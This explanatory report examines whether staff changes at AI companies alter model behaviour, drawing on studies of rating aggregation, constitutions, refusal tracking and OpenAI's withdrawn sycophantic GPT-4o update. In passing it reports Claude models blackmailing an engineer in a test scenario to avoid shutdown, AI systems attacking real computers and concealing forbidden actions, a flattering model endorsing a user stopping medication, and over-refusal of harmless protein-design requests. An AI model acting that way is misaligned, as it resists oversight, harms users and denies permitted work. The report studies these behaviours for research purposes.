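Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, while majority voting reduced it by only 0.158. The extra data can't fully explain the difference, because averaging leaves one rating per answer, just as majority voting does, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229. If one rater in three finds an answer vile and the other two don't mind it, the objection lowers the average a little but has no effect on a majority vote. Keeping only unanimous ratings did worst, perhaps partly because raters disagreed about some 85% of the answers, which left little data.

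Replacing the engineer who decides how to combine ratings could therefore matter more for toxicity than replacing every male rater with a woman. The evidence is weaker for emotional awareness, because the choice of algorithm had only a slightly larger effect than the raters' politics or ethnicity.

Ordinary turnover would also change a pool of raters much less than this experiment did, because Ali and colleagues compared models trained entirely on one group with models trained entirely on another. If a company's raters went from 50% liberal to 70% liberal, with conservatives making up the rest, and the effect were proportional to the mix, the model's emotional awareness score would rise by about one percentage point. Few users would notice that, and an outside researcher would need thousands of answers to detect it.

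The effect of turnover also depends on what a company wants from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can act as an extension of the designers, applying a standard the company has set. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a population prefers. Or they can have authority, so that their judgments count because they have a right to decide. A question such as "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the first role. Checking whether raters agree also fits that role, but it makes little sense if the company wants to know how people's preferences differ.

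Ali and colleagues gave participants short definitions but otherwise asked for their personal opinions. A company that wants raters to apply its designers' judgement can train new raters to follow the same standard as existing ones and dismiss those who don't. Rater turnover should then have less effect than the experiment suggests, and whoever writes the standard should have more influence. xAI's instructions to the raters of its chatbot Grok are an example of such a standard.

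### Rules from the public and rules from staff

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) varied who wrote the rules. Anthropic, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, compared a constitution based on input from the American public (the "Public" constitution) with the one it then used for Claude (the "Standard" constitution).

They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, who had at least heard of generative AI. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. Software then sorted the voters into two groups by opinion. Each statement's score was the share of one group expected to agree with it multiplied by the share of the other, so a rule that only one group liked scored low. A statement with 90% support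 in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the Public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the Standard one.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, with the same data, settings and random seed.

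The two models scored nearly the same on most measures. They answered 72.3% and 72.4% of questions correctly on a language test, and 85.6% and 85.2% on a mathematics test. Human raters found them about equally helpful. The Standard model was 22 Elo points ahead on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons and was only just statistically significant. The Public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

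The models also refused different questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why scientists consider it real, while the Standard model declined to answer. When asked whether to legalise murder, the Public model argued against it and the Standard model refused to discuss it. But the Public model seems to have declined survey questions about political opinions more often. Huang and colleagues attribute both tendencies to the public's emphasis on objectivity, which favours giving evidence on factual questions and staying out of disputes over values. An overall refusal rate could easily have hidden this difference, because the two tendencies partly cancel out.

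The evidence is weaker on refusals than on bias. Two of the researchers wrote prompts specifically to bring out differences between the models, and the paper reports examples but no rate. It also doesn't directly test how well either model followed its constitution. The constitutions differed in wording as well as in who wrote them. The researchers removed duplicates from the public's rules, whereas Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times, and repetition may itself affect training.

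This experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary turnover among rule-writers. A company that loses its head of policy will probably hire another professional from the same industry, whose views should be closer to the predecessor's than those of a cross-section of Americans. Even the larger change in the experiment left half of the concepts in place. But a thousand voters moderate one another, whereas a new executive with unusual opinions does not have to win the agreement of two opposing groups.

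*MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions and scored their answers on four principles. Scores for beneficence (acting for the patient's good) started high and barely changed under any constitution. Scores for autonomy (the patient's right to choose) and justice started lower and changed the most. New rule-writers may therefore have little visible effect where models already do well and almost everyone agrees, but a larger effect where a patient's wishes conflict with medical advice.

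### The same rules, taught in different ways

Someone also has to turn a constitution into training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this step at Anthropic after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Most of their tests gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

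The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these answers (85 million tokens) reduced it to about 1%. The team then got the same result with only 3 million tokens of quite different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice.

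The most important step tested in preparing the advice, by a wide margin, was having Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite the answer to fit. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. The constitution was the same with and without the step, so this is evidence against the strongest case for stability, that written rules keep a model's behaviour constant whoever applies them. A new team could inherit the constitution, leave out the rewriting and get a much worse model.

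The result also gives some support to the case for stability. Claude did the rewriting and Anthropic has published the steps, so a successor could repeat them. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results, because some implementation details may matter in ways the team has not documented. A company can lose such details when an experienced researcher leaves.

Training on texts about the constitution can change behaviour in situations that the texts never mention. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Few if any of these texts were about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Training directly on scenarios like the test improved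 the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in that way, almost never blackmailed but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Seven months later, a colleague was more pessimistic. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

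The two accounts are partly compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that one obvious method generalised badly. Their experiments mostly used older and smaller Claude models and a limited set of tests. Lindsey was setting out research priorities rather than reporting an experiment, but had seen another seven months of newer models. The experiments are better evidence of which methods work best, but Lindsey's assessment is probably more useful for judging how far any of them can be trusted in current models.

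If alignment training generalises poorly, new staff will change a model mainly in situations that resemble the training data they produce. A new team that writes careful examples about medical advice might improve the model's medical advice without changing how it behaves as a coding agent. Researchers who tested only the coding agent would wrongly conclude that the new team had made no difference.

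### From crowd workers to lab employees

These experiments support the first half of the new-values route, that the opinions of raters and rule-writers can reach a model through its training. No experiment has tested the second half, that hiring and resignations at an AI company change those opinions enough to matter.

Ali and colleagues' participants resemble a company's contract raters more than its permanent staff. Each typically spent about ten minutes on the task, worked alone and never met the others. Employees argue with one another and answer to managers, so a newcomer's opinion may have no effect or change the whole team's mind. Companies also choose employees partly because they agree with the company's aims, so two successive heads of post-training may differ less in their values than two Prolific participants. Each head still has far more influence than any rater.

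In the constitution experiment, members of the research team, several of them at Anthropic, moderated the public's proposals, reworded them and trained both models. Their skills and habits were the same for both models, so the comparison can't show what would happen if those people left.

Comparing a company's successive models doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 real conversations and places each model on four scales, one running from emotional warmth to rigour. Anthropic hopes eventually to link differences between models to training. But each model reflects many decisions, including a slightly different approach to training Claude's character, and the staff may have changed as well.

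An AI company could test whether its own staff affect how its models behave by giving two teams the same base model, constitution and budget, and asking each to prepare the training data independently. One team would then repeat the work from scratch. If the two teams' models differed no more than the two models from the same team, replacing one team with the other would probably have little effect on users. A larger difference between the teams' models would be the first experimental evidence that a lab's own staff affect its models' behaviour.

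## Refusals measured from outside, version by version

Outsiders can give released models the same set of prompts repeatedly for months and record when the responses change, though they can't have two teams train the same model and compare the results. Refusals suit this tracking because researchers can count them, using a classifier (a rule or a model that decides which responses are refusals). Once researchers have dated a shift, they can look up who joined, left or changed jobs in the months before it.

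### Counting refusals

The classifier can introduce a lot of error. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, labelled 7,040 responses by hand and used most of them to test automatic classifiers. Agreement with the human labels, again on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.37 for a search for stock refusal phrases, 0.79 for GPT-4o, and 0.81 for a much smaller model they trained on some of the labels.

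Phrase lists are especially risky for tracking refusals across versions, because companies change how their models word a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 4% of prompts both before and after an update. If the list catches 95% of the old refusals but only 60% of the new ones, the measured rate falls from 3.8% to 2.4%.

Refusals also vary by chance, so the same model can answer a prompt on one run and refuse it on the next. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, in which the researcher compares two samples from an unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and a difference between versions has to be larger to count as a real shift. Kaplan also trained models on known proportions of harmful medical advice to find out how small a shift the method could detect. A researcher who finds no change should state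 how large a change the test could have missed.

Few researchers have done this for commercial models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again (2.8% and 7.0%). But according to Kaplan, neither they nor later researchers studying deployed models stated the smallest shift they could detect.

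### Israel and abortion, August and September 2025

Dai and colleagues built AI WATCHMAN, a system that asks models to repeat Wikipedia articles and records which ones they refuse to repeat. It covers 421 social issues: 401 from the topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. Every two weeks, the system sends the same 3,121 articles to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's chatbot receives them in both English and Chinese.

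Average refusal rates for encyclopedia articles were low, ranging from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's rate was 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Dai and colleagues treat their result as confirming OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 would refuse less than earlier models.

About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. If those shares apply to the averages, the two models refused nearly the same proportion of articles for other reasons, about 1.2% and 1.1%. But the stated reasons are not reliable. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs because of its length and complexity, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Excluding every refusal that mentions length would probably remove some that had more to do with the subject.

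The count also omits evasive responses. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version without the graphic passages, and DeepSeek replaced an article about Taiwan with text calling the island an "inalienable part of China". OpenAI has deliberately moved from outright refusals towards partial answers, so a fall in outright refusals can exaggerate how much more a model will write.

AI WATCHMAN also detected two shifts that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. It began refusing "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing dangerous procedural details and dosages. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% about a week later.

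Dai and colleagues suggest political events as possible explanations, but say they can only speculate. Ceasefire negotiations over Gaza were in the news in August, and on 3 September Texas legislators passed a bill that let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication. The researchers do not propose staffing as a cause and collected no data on it.

The percentages also make the changes sound larger than they are, because a topic has at most ten articles. The Israel shift is about four articles, and GPT-5's abortion shift is two. The system normally sends each article once per round, but to check the abortion result, the researchers sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

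| Article | Regular rounds | Open refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Regularly refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | Newly refused in September | 88 (the other 12 were evasive) |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | Not refused | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

The third row shows that a single query can mislead. If a model refuses an article 75% of the time, two single queries will give different results 38% of the time even if nothing has changed. The second row is better evidence of a real shift. If GPT-4.1 had always refused "Abortion" at that rate, the chance of seeing no open refusal in any given earlier round would have been only 12%.

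No such check supports the Israel result. With hundreds of topics, several models and a new round every two weeks, a few large jumps will appear by chance, and GPT-4.1 was the least consistent model. It refused 173 articles in some rounds but not others, compared with 62 for GPT-5. Repeating every query would help, but a single round with GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210. Dai and colleagues estimate that repeating queries enough to calculate error margins could cost a hundred times as much.

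### Whether the model behind a name has changed

A cheaper approach is to test only whether the model has changed, regardless of what its answers are about. Researchers do this through a company's API, the interface that lets software query a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a standard statistical test of the hypothesis that the model is the same. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of a model's writing from two dates on features such as word count and the share of long words.

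*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a more sensitive signal: the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next token. Some APIs return the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x" many times, averaged the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and compared the averages from two periods. To see how large a difference chance alone could produce, they shuffled the samples between the periods and recalculated. In trials on open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for one earlier method.

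Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model served by a particular company) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. One was on xAI's Grok 4, and none was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish new training from new hardware. xAI did not reply to the researchers' questions, and two other companies declined to give details.

This matters for the Israel result because Chauvin and colleagues were collecting GPT-4.1's probabilities in August 2025. If their monitoring covered the days in question, a retrained model or a new hidden prompt is a less likely explanation for the extra refusals. A separate filter could change without affecting the response to "x", but GPT-4.1 refused in ordinary sentences rather than with the error codes that filters tend to produce. The remaining explanations are chance or a change too small to cross the researchers'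 deliberately strict threshold. Since the shift may not have happened, it would be unwise to look for its cause in OpenAI's staff records.

In another case, a model's behaviour changed greatly while its name stayed the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran long conversations in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They compared their October 2025 results with those of an earlier project that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. In August, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in the testing is unlikely to explain the reversal.

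OpenAI can point that API name at a new version at any time. With only two measurements, nearly two months apart, the change could have happened on any day in between, and a large AI company may lose many employees in that time. Dating a change precisely enough to compare it with a resignation requires frequent measurements.

The researcher also has to query the model the same way each time. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), one model refused in all 15 attempts to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations, but through the API the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time. Settings can also change the answers. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, but with reasoning switched off they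 were visibly worse. A company that shortened its model's reasoning to save money could therefore appear to have retrained it.

Researchers need to count refusals that come from the service around a model separately from the model's own. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the service blocked 9.5% of replies for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, but none for the open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download). Different employees may be responsible for the model and the blocking, so a researcher who counts both kinds of refusal together could attribute a change to the wrong team.

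Companies make it harder to measure refusals from outside. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and found that none let outsiders confirm that the model in use is the one described in its safety report. The name "deepseek-chat", which AI WATCHMAN also queries, referred to ten releases over nineteen months. Six of the nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

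Old versions also become unavailable. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, although Amazon planned to serve it until September. Once a model is gone, nobody can test it on questions raised by a later resignation. Some old system prompts survive, and researchers have rerun Grok's, but a system prompt is only one of the things that shape a response.

### From one generation to the next

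In an early comparison of successive models, Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The fulfilment rate, meaning the share of requests a model substantially helped with, rose from 12% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 35% for its Llama 3 70B, and fell from 33% for Google's Gemini Pro to 7% for Gemini 1.5. Xie and colleagues suggest that such variation may reveal the companies' "shifting values and priorities".

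Their most persuasive example is a narrower change in how OpenAI's models handled requests for advice on adult topics. Most earlier versions rejected most of these requests, whereas GPT-4o mostly answered them. OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024 permitted discussion of such topics but not erotica, and GPT-4o still refused every request for sexually explicit content. The match with the written policy makes the change look deliberate, but it does not show whether new employees wrote the rule or existing ones changed their minds.

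The overall rates are less robust because they depend on how the researchers word the requests. Rephrasing the requests in technical terms raised GPT-4o's fulfilment rate from 30% to 49%, a change nearly as large as that between the two Llama generations. Comparisons between versions are only meaningful if the wording stays the same.

In a more recent audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on more than seven million prompt-response pairs and concluded that refusal behaviour is more stable within a model family than between families. As evidence, they note that small Llama models refused 6.62% of harmless prompts in version 2 and 8.61% in version 3.1. These prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups. The appendix gives results for the models in between and for OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound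 risky.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, ToxiGen | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.62% | 10.38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.08% | 11.12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.61% | 3.67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99% | 0.26% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 3.24% | 0.85% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.67% | 2.91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.32% | 0.80% |

The conclusion fits Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, much better than it fits Llama. On ToxiGen, the three small Qwen models are within 0.7 percentage points of each other, while the three small Llama models are more than ten points apart. The variance is 0.12 for Qwen and, by the same calculation, about 31 for Llama. Every small Llama model refused more harmless prompts than every small Qwen model on both sets, so the families seem to differ, but with three models on each side the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The difference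 in how often they complied with harmful prompts was not significant either (p = 0.14).

Stable refusals within a family would suggest that rules, data and tests outlast the people who made them, but only if many of those people had left. Al Hasan and Biswas have no data on staff, and the periods between releases are short. Alibaba released the three Qwen models between February and September 2024. If a fifth of its team left each year (an invented figure), only about one in eight would have left in that time. Mostly the same people probably made all three models, so their similarity is weak evidence about turnover. Llama's refusals on ToxiGen halved in the three months between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which looks more like a change in training than the gradual effect of replacing staff.

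The two studies also report findings about Llama 3 that seem to conflict but can both be right. Xie and colleagues found its large version more willing to help with unsafe requests than its predecessor, while Al Hasan and Biswas found its small version more likely to refuse harmless ones on ToxiGen. Across the 21 models in the audit, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (−0.03). A company's models can therefore come to refuse more harmless requests while complying with more harmful ones, and a single refusal rate would not show this.

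The direction of change can also depend on the subject. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. On biology, however, a recent Claude model evidently refused more than earlier versions. For *RefusalBench* (2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues wrote 141 requests about protein design in sets of three, which differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. They scored each model on how well its refusals separated dangerous targets from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the dangerous requests, so the additional refusals were evidently of harmless ones.

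In that test, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, and Weidener and colleagues think the refusals came from a small set of templates rather than from the model's reasoning about each case. If so, a separate system around the model probably produced many of them. A researcher looking for an organisational cause should then start with the people who run that system, and turnover among the people who train Claude might be irrelevant.

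### Companies, countries and employees

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues made the broader claim that a model's ideological stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview. They compared the moral assessments in models' responses and found differences between models from different parts of the world, and between Chinese models with an international focus and those with a domestic one.

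"Creators" here means organisations, and comparing organisations can't separate the influence of employees' opinions from that of laws, customers or training text. The study also found that the same model gave different assessments when the researchers prompted it in different languages, which suggests that employees are only part of the explanation.

In AI WATCHMAN's tests, DeepSeek refused 31% of articles on the topics censored in China, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1. Chinese rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so those refusals would probably change little even if DeepSeek replaced its entire staff. National influence may be weaker on other subjects. Weidener and colleagues found no sign that a company's country predicted its models' refusals on biology, though their sample included only one European model.

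A staff change at one company does not change the country it operates in, the laws there or most of the available training text. A better test of employees' influence would therefore put Buyl and colleagues' questions to that company's models from before and after the change, and to models from a company whose staff had stayed. Even then, researchers could not tell from the responses whether a new employee or a long-serving executive had asked for any shift.

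## Case report: the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

A researcher needs documents or testimony from inside the company to find out who asked for a change in a model. Both exist for the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI published two explanations within a week of releasing the update. Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts about this version before its release, so the case is a useful test of whether a model's behaviour depends on who can stop a launch.

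### How the update reached users

Engineers built many versions of the update, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some ChatGPT users. A version known inside the company as HH did best. Users preferred its responses and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a vibe check. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI still finished releasing it on Friday 25 April.

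Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes more worrying reports, including one that the model had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to restore the version from late March, which staff called GG.

OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section telling the model not to be sycophantic, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025). This suggests that written rules alone do not keep a model's behaviour stable. Automated tests might have enforced the rule, but although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, OpenAI was still working on one when it launched the update.

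### Why the model flattered

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI gave a more technical explanation. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The added signal and other changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

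Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but such changes can together teach a model to flatter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original rewards score an honest reply 10 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts that lead by 4 points. The honest reply is still 6 points ahead after any one change and 2 ahead after any two. After all three, the flattering reply is 2 points ahead, and the model learns to flatter.

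OpenAI tested the combined model, but its user trial had much the same bias as the new reward. The trial measured whether people liked the model's replies and used it again, so a model trained to please people was likely to do well. The vibe check was one of the few parts of the review that could have exposed the fault, because it didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its statements how much of the flattery came from the prompt and how much from training.

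The underlying problem also predated HH, as GG was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, traced this to a change in training data, with OpenAI relying more on signals from users and less on professional evaluations of the chatbot's responses.

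According to the Journal's article, as quoted in ziyunli's notes of the same title, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on users' choices. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users loved the model. Engineers therefore kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

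### Two accounts of the testers' warning

The Times and OpenAI agree that testers had misgivings about HH, but they differ on whether the testers had identified the problem.

| | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 | OpenAI, 2 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What testers thought of HH | It felt off, and was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users | Some thought it felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style |
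| Whether they identified sycophancy | The Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss it, according to three employees | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while |
| Why OpenAI launched HH | Performance metrics won out over the vibe check | Users who tried it had responded well |

If the Times is right, the team responsible for the model's tone had recognised the fault but lacked the authority to stop HH from launching. If OpenAI is right, staff also lacked some of the necessary knowledge, because testers could tell that the model had changed but hadn't worked out what was wrong. Managers then had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good results.

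Both accounts could be accurate. Employees might have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it in their test results. The claim that nobody "explicitly flagged" it would then be true but rather misleading. The Times implies that the Slack channel existed before the launch but gives no date, and it doesn't report that the team asked the company to hold HH back. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, says the team warned against the release, which is a stronger claim than the Times made.

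OpenAI has a reason to say it overlooked the fault, since ignoring it would look worse. Employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, especially after months of news about users' delusions. Dated messages from the Slack channel would largely settle which account is right, and investigators may obtain them. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers how the company keeps users engaged and how it handles sycophancy, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

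### A warning without a veto

In both accounts, expert testers raised a concern and OpenAI launched the update anyway. This suggests that *w*, the chance that a warning stops a release, was low for warnings based on a vibe check. The accounts disagree mainly about *p*, the chance that reviewers spot a fault.

The formula for launch review treats finding a fault and delaying the launch because of it as independent, but this case suggests that they aren't. A manager is more likely to delay a launch if a test shows that the new model endorses bad decisions twice as often as the old one than if a colleague says that it feels off. Without a test for sycophancy, OpenAI's testers were less likely to identify the fault and had less evidence to show anyone who doubted them. According to the Times, they were also objecting to a version that had already performed best in the user trial.

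The evidence about changes in authority is much weaker. No source reports that the Model Behavior team could once block launches and then lost that power. The team may never have had it, since OpenAI admits that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the safety risks it tracked. HH therefore supports the idea that authority matters, but it isn't an example of a reorganisation removing it.

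It is also unclear who decided to release the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing it, but they don't say who approved it. Georgetown Law listed this as an open question in July 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production, but this general allegation is little evidence of who approved this launch.

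Georgetown Law also mentions the loss of safety staff over the previous year and a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the launch, that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. The timing is consistent with an overloaded review team, but neither account of HH describes rushed testers, and the people who gave it a vibe check noticed something wrong.

### New employees or a new business

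OpenAI had hired thousands of people since launching ChatGPT in late 2022, many of them from technology giants that, as the Times puts it, aim to keep users glued to a screen. The Information's *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era* used LinkedIn profiles to count about 630 former employees of Meta, Facebook's owner, among OpenAI's roughly 3,000 staff. Some colleagues were uneasy about this. An internal task force asked staff whether the company was becoming "too much like Meta", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*.

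One explanation is the new-values route, since people from companies that judge a product by how often users return may bring that standard with them. Turley's career fits this fairly well. He had worked at Dropbox and Instacart before joining OpenAI in the summer of 2022, and early the next year OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley told the Times that the tracking was controversial, because colleagues had cared about whether a demonstration impressed people and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure, and HH did well on it.

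However, the timing is evidence against mass hiring as the origin of that measure. OpenAI began tracking usage within months of ChatGPT's launch, before most of the newcomers could have arrived. Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook who became OpenAI's chief executive of applications, held her first all-hands meeting in the summer of 2025, after the company withdrew HH. The count of former Meta employees also dates from after the failure, and it doesn't show how many of them worked on training or launches.

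Departures don't explain the training method any better. Palazzolo and Huang, in *A Flurry of Leadership Departures at OpenAI; Meta Flexes Its Advantage*, reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was leaving, along with the chief research officer and the head of post-training. Murati had opposed the company's intense focus on user growth, according to The Decoder. But engineers had apparently trained early versions of GPT-4o on users' choices before its first release in May 2024, while all three were still at OpenAI. Their absence might have made it easier to approve HH a few months later, though no source connects the two.

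Commercial strategy explains more of the evidence than hiring does. ChatGPT turned OpenAI from a research organisation into a business with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI hoped many of them would pay. Such a business needs product managers and needs to know whether customers come back, so the same strategy would lead it to hire product managers and to track return visits. Another head of ChatGPT would very probably have used the same metric.

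Still, tracking return visits didn't oblige OpenAI to launch HH. The company could have used the metric and also given the Model Behavior team a veto. If hiring had an effect, it may have changed how managers weighed the two kinds of evidence. To test that, a researcher would need to know who took part in the decision, where they had worked before and what each argued.

### New launch rules and a merged team

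In its statement of 2 May, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial had gone well. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

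The sycophancy tests should raise *p* and the blocking rule should raise *w*. But the statement doesn't specify who can block a launch or whether a senior manager can overrule them, so *w* could remain low in practice. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had made the changes. The company's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the kind the new rule calls for, but so much else had changed in 16 months that the rule may not have been the reason.

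OpenAI then reorganised the team whose doubts it had overridden. In an August 2025 memo, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the Model Behavior team of roughly 14 researchers would join the larger Post Training team and report to its leader, Max Schwarzer. TechCrunch saw the memo and reported it in September, and TechBriefly reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the change. Joanne Jang, the team's founding leader, moved to a new group that would design interfaces for working with AI. Chen said personality had become critical to developing the models, so the people who worked on it should be closer to core model development.

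The merger came about four months after the failure, so it cannot have caused it. It is also unlikely to explain GPT-5's behaviour, since OpenAI released that model on 7 August and the Model Behavior team had contributed to it. Any effect would have to appear in later models.

That effect could be good or bad. Researchers who help train a model can correct its manner early, instead of testing only the finished version, when they can do little except object. But the team now reports to the person responsible for the training it might need to criticise, so its objections may be easier to dismiss.

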